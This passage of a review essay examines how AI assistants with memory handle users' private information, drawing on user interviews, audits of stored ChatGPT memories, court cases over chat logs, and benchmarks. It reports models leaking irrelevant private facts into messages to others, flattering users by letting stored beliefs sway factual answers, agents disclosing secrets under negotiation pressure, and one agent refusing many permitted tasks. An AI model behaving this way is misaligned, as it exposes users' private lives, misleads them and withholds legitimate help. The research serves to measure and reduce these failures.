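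Ma and colleagues' own evidence shows that they go too far in calling Character.AI a private space free from the context collapse of social media. Their model labelled 552 posts as being about embarrassment over chats. One user thought life would be over if an acquaintance saw their chats, and began inventing names. Another avoided real details so they could deny that a chat was theirs. These users were alone with a bot but still had a "nightmare reader", who was someone they knew, as on Twitter. A third user reported that a bot had produced their full legal name when their persona had only a first name.

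The number of posts expressing embarrassment is a rough guide at best. In a check of 400 posts, the model found emotional outcomes in 74, while the researchers found them in 33. Forum posts also come from people willing to discuss their chats in public, which presumably excludes the most embarrassed users.

### What users think the assistant remembers

People can sort or withhold what they tell an assistant only if they know it may come up in later chats. One participant in Taheri and colleagues' study learned during the interview that assistants have memory. Another had memory switched on but had never looked at it. A blind participant who uses ChatGPT to process transcripts about blindness didn't recall telling it that they were blind, and believed it had inferred this. Taheri and colleagues note that earlier studies of ChatGPT's memory also found that users value being remembered but only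 partly understand what it stores.

*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) describes people who knew about the memory and weighed its benefits against their privacy. They liked not having to repeat themselves, and for some the sense of closeness outweighed their concern about privacy. They were generally happy for a model to remember harmless facts about their tasks, and set up private zones for sensitive ones. Those with a technical background also feared what someone could learn by combining many small facts. This is the danger of Goffman's latent secrets, which a user who judges each fact separately is likely to miss.

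Some users check what their assistants have stored about them. The participant who does research for clients periodically asks each assistant what it remembers, finds the answer about 90% right, and corrects the rest. This catches mistakes like the invented employers, though an assistant's account of its memory may be incomplete. Another participant used a browser's developer tools to read what the service had stored. Checking has since become harder in one respect. According to *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, ChatGPT replaced its default list of memories with a summary in September 2026, so users no longer see the specific entries unless they change the default.

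One of Chiu and Foote's participants assumed that the company would keep a copy of any deleted chat. Several others worried more about the company losing their data than about it holding too much, because the companion they were fond of consisted largely of those conversations. They had a reason to keep their chats whether or not they trusted the company.

These beliefs limit what anyone can conclude from a user's openness. Someone who doesn't know that the assistant may bring up Monday's chat on Friday has no reason to be careful on Monday, whatever Goffman's account predicts for people who do know.

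### What people say they would share

The American Foundation for the Blind surveyed 1,070 American AI users with disabilities and 665 without for *The AI Quagmire* (2026). Its follow-up, *Innovation for Access* (2026), used the same data to study AI as assistive technology, including tools that describe images to people who can't see them. Taheri and colleagues cite the follow-up's findings that 60% of respondents would prefer an AI tool to a human for reading sensitive documents if the tool neither saved nor shared the images, but that only 17% of disabled respondents would if a technology company received them.

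The reader and the document are the same in both questions, and only the company's access differs. The result is what one would expect if people judge the assistant and the company separately, and it comes from many more people than the 12 interviews. As Taheri and colleagues cite them, the 60% refers to respondents in general and the 17% to disabled respondents, so the difference between the figures may not exactly measure the effect of the company's access. The answers are also about an imagined choice, whereas a blind person who needs to read a bank letter late at night may have an app available but no person to help.

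Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, seem at first to find the opposite. They gave 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each, in which somebody else received the user's ChatGPT conversations. The scenarios varied seven details at random, including who received the chats, why, what they were about and whether the user had agreed. In one, a hospital might want health conversations to train a model, and in another, an insurance company might want all conversations for advertising. Participants rated how appropriate each use was and how much it would concern them.

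On a 100-point scale, people rated a use about 4 points less appropriate if nobody had told them about the collection than if someone had asked for their consent. Leaving in personal details lowered the rating by about 2 points, and leaving the chats unanonymised lowered it by about 1. The recipient, the purpose and the subject of the chats made no detectable difference. The average rating was only 37.6, so even the detectable effects are small next to the general disapproval.

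In terms of contextual integrity, people cared about the transmission principle and hardly at all about the recipient. But every recipient in the scenarios was an outsider. Tran and colleagues did not ask whether an assistant might use a fact from one chat in another, or compare the assistant with the company that runs it. Their result fits fairly well with the cautious interview participants, who also had general rules for institutions and made few distinctions among them.

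The two studies differ on whether the purpose of data use matters to people. Five of Taheri and colleagues' participants would accept further use of their data if it served a common good, such as research, and did not identify them. Tran and colleagues' respondents rated research into AI's risks about the same as personalised advertising. People may say in conversation that purpose matters but overlook it by the twentieth scenario of a survey, or the interviewees may have been unusual.

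Tran and colleagues also asked what access people would give a chatbot in return for more personalised answers. Willingness averaged 62.9 out of 100 for chat history but only 16.6 for email and 21.4 for the user's device. Offering a subscription worth $200 a month raised willingness to share email to just 24.7. Connected agents depend on this kind of access, so the result looks discouraging for their makers, but "more personalized responses" is a vague reward. Someone who refuses to share their inbox for that might well share it to get a refund, and only a record of what people connect could show whether they do.

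People's stated concern about privacy is a poor guide to what they tell ChatGPT. Of the 300 respondents, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and on average they doubted that theirs would stay private. Yet 47% had discussed health with ChatGPT. At least 29%, the smallest possible overlap between the two groups, both considered such chats sensitive and had used them to discuss health. They may have withheld the most sensitive details, which a survey of topics can't detect.

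That counts against a simple version of the fifth prediction, that users who can't keep things apart will hold back, since doubt alone evidently doesn't stop people who want help from sharing. The interviews fit a narrower version better. The blind participant in assistive technology told assistants only how to present information, which reveals little to any reader, and said they might share more if they could control what the service kept. The user with separate assistants for business and personal life spoke to them freely. But 12 people are too few to show that the separation caused the openness, and the cautious participants feared being read by a company, whereas Twitter users worried about a boss or parent.

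Some people did neither. The participant with the spinal cord injury is open with everyone, and so has no audience to hide the injury from. Another, who is blind and has several other disabilities, wanted the assistant to remember everything on the one condition that nobody else could get into the account, but was using a sibling's account at the time.

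## Audits of stored memories and reports of chats reaching others

Researchers can examine what an assistant has stored about users instead of relying on what users think it remembers. European data protection law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and ChatGPT lets users export their chats. Until recently, the export also included each memory ChatGPT had saved and the message that came just before it.

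### 2,050 memories from 65 people

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed the files of 80 ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States. They found 2,050 saved memories, belonging to 65 of the users. They use "self-portrait" to mean the picture that ChatGPT assembles from what users have disclosed about themselves.

They searched the user's message before each memory for words such as "remember", "save" and "note that". Only 84 of the memories (4%) followed such a request, so ChatGPT had saved the other 96% unasked. A keyword search misses requests in other words, such as "bear in mind that I'm vegetarian", but it would have to miss a great many for most of the memories to have been requested. Users may still have wanted memories they didn't ask for. Most of the disabled people whom Taheri and colleagues interviewed were glad not to have to repeat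 themselves.

A language model, GPT-4o, then compared each memory with the definitions in European law. It found personal data in 28% of the memories, and data from the specially protected categories, which include health, religion and political opinions, in 7%. Health information appeared for 35% of users. That must mean 35% of the 65 people who had any memories, or about 23 people, because the same analysis found personal data for 91% of users, and 91% of all 80 users would be 73, more than the number who had memories. Only about 4% of the memories concerned health, so few of these users had many health memories.

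These percentages are approximate. Two of the researchers labelled 100 memories themselves, and they agreed with each other 88% of the time but with the model only 74%. Still, OpenAI stated on its help pages that it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked.

About half of the memories described a state of mind, most often something the user wanted. One recorded that a user had been "feeling lonely at times, despite having friends and family". Another recorded that a user relied on ChatGPT for advice because doctors were hard to reach and money was short. Either memory could help in a later chat about the same problem, but would probably be of little use in writing a cover letter.

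Most of the memories were accurate. When GPT-4o compared them with the user's history, it rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. The better-known figure of 84% measures how many of a memory's words appear somewhere in the user's history, which is a much easier test. Some of the unsupported memories may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't see. Others were guesses, such as "User likes Nirvana" for a user who had asked for bands like Nirvana.

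Another user, apparently inventing a character, asked ChatGPT to give somebody a more interesting job than travel writer. ChatGPT saved a note that this person was now creative director at a sustainable fashion brand. A person or model who reads the note later may not realise that the character is fictional. The teacher who writes jokes as Dot Marlowe runs the same risk.

### Do memories hold more than the chats did?

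The second audit, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, compared memories with the conversations they came from. It used 179,057 conversations that 1,057 people in India, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan had exported by February 2026. The researchers found 7,051 memory records from 766 of these people, each covering one conversation, so fewer than 4% of the conversations had left a memory. However, some conversations dated from before ChatGPT had the feature, and some users had probably switched it off. A keyword search in four languages, which allowed for misspellings, found that users had asked for 4.6% of the records. This is very close to the figure from the first audit, which covered a very different group of countries.

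The audit used another language model, Llama 3.3, to look for health information. The model found it in 21% of conversations and 41% of memory records, which suggests that ChatGPT is much more likely to keep a fact if it concerns health.

The 41% figure is not very reliable. Nearly two-thirds of the records labelled as health disclosures were in a category for age, gender or occupation given as background to a health question. The model also scored each record's risk from 1 to 5, and its instructions reserved 1 (no risk) for text that contained no personal health data or was entirely general. It gave 82% of all memory records a 1, so at least 1,608 of the 2,899 records it labelled as health disclosures must have received that score. Going by the scores instead, about 21% of conversations and 18% of memory records contained something about the user's health.

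High-risk material made up 3.6% of both the conversations and the memory records. These totals don't support the paper's claim that memory disproportionately keeps high-risk diagnoses. Symptoms made up a smaller share of the memory records than of the conversations, while the share of patient numbers and other direct identifiers rose from about 0.4% to 1%. That rise is based on only 68 records, but a change of this sort would make a person easier to identify.

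Two of the researchers checked 200 of the model's labels and accepted 94% of them. This is a more lenient test than the one Dash and colleagues used, because people shown an answer may accept one they wouldn't have chosen themselves. The researchers also instructed the model to assume any symptom was the user's own unless the user explicitly said otherwise, so some of the illnesses probably belong to relatives.

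A more convincing worry is that ChatGPT can record a temporary condition as if it were lasting. One example, which the researchers altered to protect the user, records that the "User experiences a persistent dry cough" and a low evening fever. A cough in March will probably be gone by October, but nothing in the memory shows that the illness was brief. The audit gives examples but no count, so it can't show how often this happens.

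*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) measured a similar loss in other agents. One of them, OpenJarvis, stored proposals that came with a limit on where they applied, but it kept the limit for only 4–11% of them. The limit is roughly what contextual integrity calls a transmission principle, and an assistant that has lost it can't apply it later.

Both audits probably underestimate what ChatGPT can draw on, because they cover only saved memories and ChatGPT can also consult past chats. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tested five commercial assistants in June and July 2026, using accounts for two invented people. On average, the memory visible to users contained about 20% fewer personal details than the assistants had stored. All five could still produce some details after the researchers had deleted everything. Columbia Journalism Review's *Your Chatbot's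 Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) reports an earlier finding by Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology that deleted memories sometimes came back.

Since a summary replaced ChatGPT's memory list, the export file no longer appears to include the entries, so researchers who want to repeat either audit will need another way to get this data.

### Who gives researchers their chats

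The 80 people in the first audit came from a group of 300 whom Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) recruited for *Bowling with ChatGPT* on Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies. Recruits needed at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT and 90 days of activity, and they received $5 for donating their chats. Of the 80, nearly three-quarters were men and two-thirds were under 35.

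The people in the second audit came from a similar website, Clickworker. Two-thirds were men and more than three-quarters were under 35. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), which used the same panel, describes it as a convenience sample of people willing to share their history for payment. According to *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), the recruitment notice promised that software would remove names and contact details on the participant's own device before upload. This sensible precaution also removed some of the identifying details that the health audit later tried to count.

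Many people decline to share their chat history even when they are paid. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) describes a separate study of established ChatGPT users in the United States, Britain and Canada, in which only 767 of 2,884 participants finished and handed over their history.

This selection could bias the results in either direction. Someone with hundreds of conversations has had more chances to mention an illness, so the 35% figure for health memories may be too high for ordinary users. But people with a lot to hide are presumably less likely to donate, and donors can delete embarrassing chats first. The data can't show which effect is larger.

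Donated histories have one advantage over chats written for a study, because the donors wrote theirs before they had heard of the researchers and so had no reason to be careful in front of them. Karnam and colleagues contrast donated histories with WildChat, a public collection of chats whose users knew from the start that others would see what they typed.

The two audits show that ChatGPT stores facts from different parts of a person's life, usually without being asked. Neither audit tracked how a memory was used in later conversations, so evidence that these facts turn up in the wrong context has to come from individual cases.

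### The wrong book

In *LLM enshittification mechanism #1*, the sociologist Mark Carrigan describes asking GPT-5.2, ChatGPT's model at the time, about a book draft. Its replies kept referring to a different book. Carrigan thought this was "the most widespread hallucination I've seen in years" until he remembered discussing the other book with ChatGPT a month earlier.

Carrigan suspects that the word "book" was enough to bring up the old conversation. When he showed the model his account, it agreed and added that it had "collapsed contexts". Its agreement is poor evidence, because it had just read his diagnosis and probably couldn't inspect the search that had gone wrong. The model also explained the mistake using themes from the other book.

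Carrigan also looked at what ChatGPT had stored about him. It had wrongly recorded that he had a son and that he was taking a supplement for ADHD. It had correctly recorded that he liked a vanilla matcha latte with coconut milk, and that someone he knew liked a pumpkin spice one. He thinks these records have improved since an earlier model, but he advises people to turn memory off.

Only Carrigan saw the assistant confuse the two books, and neither book was a secret from the other's readers. In Goffman's terms, he was a client whose service specialist had opened the wrong file. The mix-up was still context collapse inside the assistant, because material from one conversation displaced what he was saying in another. He lost time and was somewhat baffled. An author who knew less about these systems might have taken longer to find the cause, or blamed the draft.

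### Chats that users made public

In 2025 Meta's AI app had a public feed on which users could post their conversations. Meta kept chats private unless the user chose to share them, but some users posted questions about their health or legal troubles, apparently without realising that strangers could read them.

ChatGPT users had a similar problem that summer. They could create a link to a chat and send it to a friend, and an extra option let search engines list the page. OpenAI removed that option in July 2025, saying that people had made some chats public by accident. By then the Internet Archive had already preserved copies, and journalists later downloaded 93,268 shared chats from it. The pages didn't show who had shared them, though people often identify themselves in what they write.

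Davis and Jurgenson would call these context collisions, since they merged audiences the users had meant to keep apart. The assistant's memory didn't cause them. Each user published a single conversation, which could also have happened with a chatbot that had no memory of past chats. Clearer buttons would prevent most such accidents, but they wouldn't have helped Carrigan.

### Courts, employers and police

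A court can also expose chats to people the user never had in mind. *Young People Are Using ChatGPT for Therapy, but the Conversations Lack Privacy* (Lubbe and Epstein, 2025) reports that in May 2025 a judge in the copyright case between *The New York Times* and OpenAI ordered the company to keep all ChatGPT users' queries. The order included deleted chats. In January 2026 the court upheld an order that OpenAI hand over 20 million chats, with identifying details removed. The users were not parties to the case and had no say in what happened to their chats.

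Other disputes have been about one person's chats. American law offers two main protections for someone preparing a legal case. Attorney–client privilege covers confidential communication with a lawyer to get legal advice, and the work-product doctrine covers material prepared for a lawsuit.

After learning that he was the target of a fraud investigation, Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, used Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to work out what he might argue in his defence. FBI agents later searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording these chats. Heppner claimed that the documents were legally protected, but Judge Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, ruled that prosecutors could read them.

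Rakoff gave three reasons for rejecting attorney–client privilege. Claude is not a lawyer, and privilege requires a relationship with a licensed professional who has duties to the client and can be disciplined for breaking them. The chats were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect them, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. Finally, Heppner had not gone to Claude for legal advice in the sense privilege requires. Rakoff considered this last point a closer call, and suggested that the answer might have been different if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude. He rejected the work-product claim because Heppner had prepared the documents on his own.

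The first reason effectively means that Claude holds no entrusted secrets in Goffman's sense. The second rests on the assumption that the company receives everything its users type. Taheri and colleagues' cautious participants made a similar assumption.

A federal court in Michigan took a different view on 10 February 2026, the same day Rakoff announced his decision in court. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, an employment case, a woman representing herself had used ChatGPT to help draft her documents. The defendants asked for everything about her use of AI. *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom* recounts her reply that they couldn't discover what she thought, because "that's my thought process". The court agreed that the work-product doctrine protected her chats. eDiscovery Today's *Preoccupation with Plaintiff's Use of AI* (2026) quotes the judge's view that such programs are "tools, not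 persons", although there may be administrators behind them.

The two judges disagreed about whether the chats had a human audience. Rakoff gave great weight to the administrators in the background, who mattered very little to the Michigan judge. But much of the difference in outcome comes from the law each judge applied. Telling a third party usually destroys attorney–client privilege, whereas work-product protection normally survives unless the material reaches an opponent or is likely to. Warner was also acting as her own lawyer, while Heppner had lawyers who hadn't asked for his reports.

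Later decisions have mostly protected people preparing for a lawsuit. Mintz's *Three Courts, No Consensus* (2026) groups *Warner* with *Morgan v. V2X*, a Colorado case in which the court also treated AI as an instrument rather than a third party, but Reed Smith's *Think Before You Prompt* points out that the prompts were not directly at issue in *Morgan*. A Texas court read one side's ChatGPT conversations in private and held that sharing information with ChatGPT doesn't necessarily waive work-product protection, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026).

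National Law Review's *New York Court Recognizes Work-Product Protection for AI Prompts and Outputs* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a New York judge cancelled subpoenas that would have made an AI company hand over a self-represented defendant's prompts, uploads and results. New England Biz Law Update (2026) reports that by July several courts had reached the same conclusion about people representing themselves.

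These rulings would give the teacher little reason to expect protection if she later sued the school and her antidepressant became relevant, because her questions about it have nothing to do with preparing a lawsuit. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that chats with an AI deserve the same kind of legal protection as talks with doctors and lawyers. Meanwhile, the company's lawyers have asked a judge to dismiss a privacy suit on the grounds that the user had agreed that her prompts might go to third parties, as MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports.

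Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026) searched public records and local news for their *Washington Post* article, *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, and found 12 court cases over two years that cited chatbot logs. In one, a teenager had sued several social media companies over his mental health. The companies' lawyers put his private ChatGPT conversations into the record, including one in which he asked what his father had meant by a remark about money and happiness. The teenager's lawyer said the logs did not affect the outcome.

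A tyre salesman in Michigan was sued by his former employer for taking customers to a rival. His lawyer volunteered a full search of his devices to show that he had nothing to hide. The search turned up a chat in which he had asked an AI assistant whether Yahoo could recover an email he had deleted, even under a court order. He had asked the assistant about a problem with his front, in Goffman's sense, and the people he was presenting it to read the question. In August 2026 the judge ordered him to pay some of the employer's legal fees.

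Police often get chats more simply, by asking to look through someone's phone. A criminal defence lawyer told Waldvogel and De Vynck that most people agree. A student in Missouri did so after somebody damaged 17 cars, and police found that he had asked ChatGPT that night whether anyone could know it was him.

Sometimes the company is the first to read a chat. OpenAI's software scans conversations for signs of danger and passes some to human reviewers, who report a user to the police if they see an imminent and credible threat to others. In May 2026 the FBI alerted police in Florida after OpenAI reported a man who had repeatedly told ChatGPT that he planned to rape and murder his former girlfriend. He had also been sending her anonymous messages, and later pleaded guilty. Few people would object to that report, but it required someone at OpenAI to read his chats. According to Law360's *OpenAI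 Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, a proposed class action filed in September 2026 alleges that outside contractors also review millions of ordinary chats.

All of these people reached the chats through the law or the company's rules, and would have done so even if the assistant had no memory. A diary or a search history can end up in court in the same way. But an assistant keeps so much in one account that opponents who might once have had to question the teacher's colleague, her pharmacist and her fellow comic could find all three conversations there.

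### How often chats reach the wrong people

Twelve court cases in two years is a minimum, because police and civil litigants don't have to present everything they obtain, and many local cases never reach a newspaper. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments and police in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. That is still roughly one account per ten million users, based on the 900 million weekly users that Jarin and colleagues cite. OpenAI's count also leaves out chats that police found on somebody's phone, which seems to be the more common way for police to obtain them.

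The audits can't show how often users are harmed either, because they counted what ChatGPT had stored. A health note that never leaves the account may help its owner and do no harm.

These cases do count against the third prediction, that exposure would come mainly when an assistant writes or acts in front of other people. In nearly all of them, someone read a record of the chat itself. The clearest exception is Liv, the agent that told a group of friends about its owner's family call.

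The prediction may still prove correct. Journalists can easily find court filings and public feeds, but a parent who gets an email that reveals too much is unlikely to report it, or even to know that the extra detail came from another conversation. Connected agents are also much newer than chat logs. Dots and Muse reached the public only in September 2026, after most of these cases had begun. An audit of the emails such agents send could show whether the prediction is right, but users who donated their emails would have to hand over other people's messages too.

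## Tests of whether models keep contexts apart

Researchers usually test assistants on invented users because donated emails would expose the people who wrote to the donor. They give a model some facts about an invented user, ask it to write to that user's landlord or employer, and count the facts in the message that don't belong there. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a scoring rule, so researchers can compare models.

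Early privacy benchmarks mostly asked a model to judge whether someone in a short scenario should pass on a piece of information. Later ones examine what agents do, according to the history in *MPCI-Bench* (2026). A model may answer a question about a norm correctly and then break that norm while writing an email.

### An invented user and 147 facts

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests assistants with persistent memory. Earlier benchmarks typically gave a model one secret to keep and one thing to say, whereas *CIMemories* has ten invented users with an average of 147 facts each.

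Software first makes up a person's name, age and address, and picks three events in their life, such as a promotion or a spouse's infidelity. A language model then works out how these events affect the person's money, health, housing and so on. It writes each fact as a memory, such as "The divorce case was filed under number DC-2024-4589."

Mireshghallah and colleagues wrote 49 tasks, each with a purpose and a recipient, such as applying to a bank's loan officer for a loan. GPT-5 then labelled every fact as necessary or inappropriate for every task. It did this ten times as each of three characters based on privacy surveys: someone who distrusts organisations, someone who weighs drawbacks against benefits, and someone who isn't worried. The researchers kept a label only when the answers were unanimous. That left an average task with about 7 facts to share and 84 to withhold. The other 56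 or so, nearly two-fifths of the total, don't affect the scores.

In the test, a model receives all the user's memories and writes a complete message to the recipient. A second model then lists the facts that the message states in full. Completeness is the share of necessary facts that the message contains, averaged over tasks. Violation is the share of a user's facts that the model reveals in at least one task where they are inappropriate.

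Each model attempted every task five times. Qwen-3 32B had the highest violation score, 69%, and GPT-4o had the lowest, 15%. GPT-4o also had the lowest completeness score, 44%, so it leaked less partly because it said less. But a model doesn't have to leak more to be more useful. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 had similar completeness scores, 57% and 59%, but GPT-5 leaked 25% of the facts and Claude Sonnet 4 leaked 44%.

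Some of the leaked details were plainly irrelevant, such as the legal fees and withheld bonus listed in a patient's message to an emergency room. Others were related to the message's subject but unnecessary. GPT-5 gave a university's financial aid office 82% of the financial facts it needed and 14% of those it didn't. Mireshghallah and colleagues call this a granularity failure, meaning that the model draws on the right part of someone's life but fails to separate the details that belong in the message from those that don't.

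The scores leave out hints because the second model counts only facts stated in full. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), which reused this test, showed that an attacker could sometimes tell from a message that the model had a particular memory, even when the message never discussed that memory. The violation scores are therefore minimums for these tasks.

### From 0.1% to 25%

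GPT-5's violation score was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40. It reached 25.1% when the researchers ran each prompt five times. The score was bound to rise because a fact that leaks once counts as leaked from then on. The increase does not mean that GPT-5 became less discreet with use, since it began every task with no record of its earlier messages.

If each task had an independent 0.1% chance of leaking a given fact, the chance of at least one leak after 40 tasks would be 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or about 3.9%. The real figure is about two and a half times as high.

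Even if no fact leaked twice, 40 tasks that each leaked 0.1% of the facts would leak only 4% in total, so dependence between the leaks can't explain the gap. To reach 9.6%, the tasks must have leaked at least 0.24% of the facts on average, which means the first task leaked unusually few. Its subject may have been easy. Across ten profiles, 0.1% is only one or two facts, which is too few to be a good baseline for measuring growth.

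The score rose from 9.6% on one run to 25.1% over five. It would have stayed at 9.6% if the same facts had leaked every time, and reached about 40% if every fact had had an equal and independent chance of leaking on each run. The result in between suggests that some facts leak repeatedly while others leak by chance. A user who finds no leaks in one draft therefore can't assume that the next draft will have none.

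Most people send one message per task, so 9.6% is closer to ordinary use. It amounts to about 14 of a user's 147 facts over 40 messages. This is far less alarming than 69%, but those 14 facts could easily include the divorce.

Another experiment gives better evidence that a fuller memory leads to more violations. For five of the profiles, the researchers kept the number of necessary facts constant and gradually added inappropriate ones. GPT-5's violations rose steadily, while its completeness stayed the same.

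### When only the user reads the answer

Every message in CIMemories goes to someone other than the user. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions whose answers only the user reads. Each of its 500 cases has a question and 4 to 16 memories.

In 200 cases, the memories include facts from another part of the user's life that the answer doesn't need. The researchers looked for cross-domain leakage, such as school experiences turning up in medical advice. Sometimes a model applied the user's traits to other people in the question.

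Another 200 cases test for flattery, which the researchers call memory-induced sycophancy. The user asks a question with an objective answer, and the memories contain a belief or a claim to expertise that might sway the model. If it does, an opinion from one conversation affects what the user is told as fact in another, which is an odd form of context collapse. The last 100 cases require a memory, so a model can't do well overall by ignoring every memory.

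Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% for leakage and about 98% for flattery. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rates, 4% and 59%, but it failed to make full use of a relevant memory in 23% of the cases that called for one. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 2% of those cases, but its leakage rate was 18%. Using relevant memories and keeping subjects apart seem to be largely separate abilities.

These rates don't describe everyday answers, partly because a model failed a leakage or flattery case if any one of three attempts went wrong. A model with a 53% failure rate under that rule would fail between 22% and 53% of single attempts, depending on how often it failed the same case more than once.

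Pulipaka and colleagues also used a search program to find difficult cases. It varied the questions and memories, favoured combinations that made three models fail, and tried the most effective ones on three more models. People then checked that the cases were realistic. Realistic cases can still be rare. When the researchers randomly shuffled memories among the leakage cases, the failure rate fell by a factor of 2 to 12.

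### Agents that write to other people

An agent connected to a user's apps finds information in places the user may have forgotten about. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) gave 15 agents the contents of a user's calendar, messages, to-do list and other apps. In each of 117 scenarios, an agent had to write something that included certain items and left out others.

On average, the agents leaked in 68% of scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 14% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98%, although Gemini was also the best at including what the recipient needed. GPT-5.4 leaked in 19%, but it refused 42% of the tasks and leaked in 32% of those it attempted.

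Goel and Gurevych also used a search program to find scenarios that cause leaks, and they advise treating the rates as a ranking of agents rather than an estimate of real-world risk. Some of the leaks are debatable. In one, a user said that Nora wanted a status update and asked the agent to check the to-do list and message her "with the remaining". Claude Opus 4.7 sent all 12 items, including ones about a plumber, a vet and a dry cleaner. A human assistant might have left those out or taken the request literally.

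Other leaks are harder to excuse, such as when Claude Sonnet 4.6 included confidential personnel information about three of the user's staff in an update for a colleague.

Agents can also reveal a secret under pressure from other people. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents negotiated over work tasks on behalf of employees. One employee did not want to be paired with Bob, and the agents were told not to disclose personal information. Of 135 agents that sought a different task, 41 revealed the preference, usually to explain why they couldn't take the first one. Only five mentioned harassment or the employee's threat to quit. In all 38 cases where the researchers read the agent's reasoning, the disclosure followed a step in the process, such as a coin flip or a direct question. An agent in this position may be unable to get the right task, answer honestly and keep the secret all at once.

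Late-2026 models still have trouble keeping contexts apart, though the evidence on the strongest ones is indirect. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, all in its top group, broke a rule in 22–24% of runs, but that figure covers all rules, not just those about disclosure. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

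The most direct recent test used GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the weaker models on that benchmark. In *HEAMS*, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026; a different Goel) had it write 729 messages with several kinds of memory. When Luna could see all the stored facts, 95% of its messages were helpful and 69% leaked something. With no memory, only 34% were helpful and 3% leaked something.

These figures aren't comparable with GPT-5's, so they don't show that models have become worse. Luna's 69% is the share of messages that leaked anything, whereas GPT-5's scores are the share of a user's facts that leaked at least once over many tasks. An average task in HEAMS also had fewer than 3 facts to withhold, presumably most of them close to the subject, while an average task in CIMemories had 84, most of them unrelated to the message. A fair comparison would require running the same test on both generations of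 models, but no one seems to have published such a rerun of CIMemories.

The best models can now evidently be discreet, since GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 leaked far less than others on the same tests. But newer or larger models don't reliably leak less. *CI-Work* (2026), a benchmark for workplace agents, found that neither greater size nor deeper reasoning resolved the conflict between privacy and usefulness. Reasoning reduced leaks in one Qwen model that Mireshghallah and colleagues tested. In PersistBench, reasoning was associated with fewer leaks in Kimi K2 and more in another Qwen model.

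### What the remedies cost

The table shows how leaks and usefulness changed when researchers tried to make models more discreet. Each row compares a system with and without a remedy. The rows use different tests, so results can be compared only within a row.

| Remedy | Source | Leaks | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to name the recipient and what suits them before writing | Goel and Gurevych | 52% → 16% of attempted tasks | 63% → 86% of tasks include everything required |
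| Separate model that cuts items from the finished draft | Goel and Gurevych | 38% → 10% of tasks | 63% → 23% of tasks include everything required |
| Filter that passes on sensitive memories only if the task needs them | Goel and colleagues | 58% → 32% of tasks | 75% → 70% of messages helpful |
| Separate model that selects memories for each question | Pulipaka and colleagues | 50% → 31% of cases | 81% → 73% of cases make full use of relevant memories |
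| Strict cut-off on similarity between memory and question | Pulipaka and colleagues | 50% → 0% of cases | 80% → 3% of cases make full use of relevant memories |

The first row seems to contradict Mireshghallah and colleagues, who found that privacy instructions made GPT-5 leak less only by making it say less. Their strictest instruction called for the "ABSOLUTE MINIMUM" and put privacy above everything else. The more successful instruction in the first row made the agent think about who would read the message, which is much closer to what Goffman's performers do. Some of its gain may have come from fewer refusals, since GPT-5.4 was one of the three models in that experiment. Testing three models on difficult cases can't show that the instruction would work everywhere, but the instruction is easy to try.

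Filters work better when they are given the task. The separate model in the second row was given a draft without the task and removed information the recipient needed. The filter in the third row checked each memory against the current request and withheld sensitive ones in uncertain cases. It raised the share of messages that were both helpful and free of leaks from 31% to 46%, but more than half were still unhelpful, leaked information, or both.

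The small loss of helpfulness in that row is a little misleading because the filter was added to a memory system that already retrieved only some of the stored facts. Compared with showing Luna everything, the filtered system cut helpful messages from 95% to 70%.

*Minim* (2026) describes a stricter filter that runs locally, before the screen's content reaches the agent. It suppressed about 90% of the sensitive content that a task didn't need, and kept only about 12% of all content. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) examines how memories are arranged, because most tests give the model a flat list and leave it to work out which memories are relevant. Grouping memories by area of life might help.

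Developers can also train a model on contextual norms. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) accepts that this reduces inappropriate disclosure, but proposes enforcing the norms outside the model because training still leaves the decision to it. Further training for helpfulness can have the opposite effect. In *Privacy Collapse* (2026), it made a model more likely to bring up private memories where they didn't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

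Users can try to control the memory themselves. In HEAMS, the best system carried out 47% of requests to forget a fact, and no system correctly made more than 4% of requested corrections. A rule against storing certain kinds of information, such as health details, worked better. The system could later recall at most 16% of the forbidden facts, but it also lost about 16% of the permitted ones.

### Delegates that know when to tell

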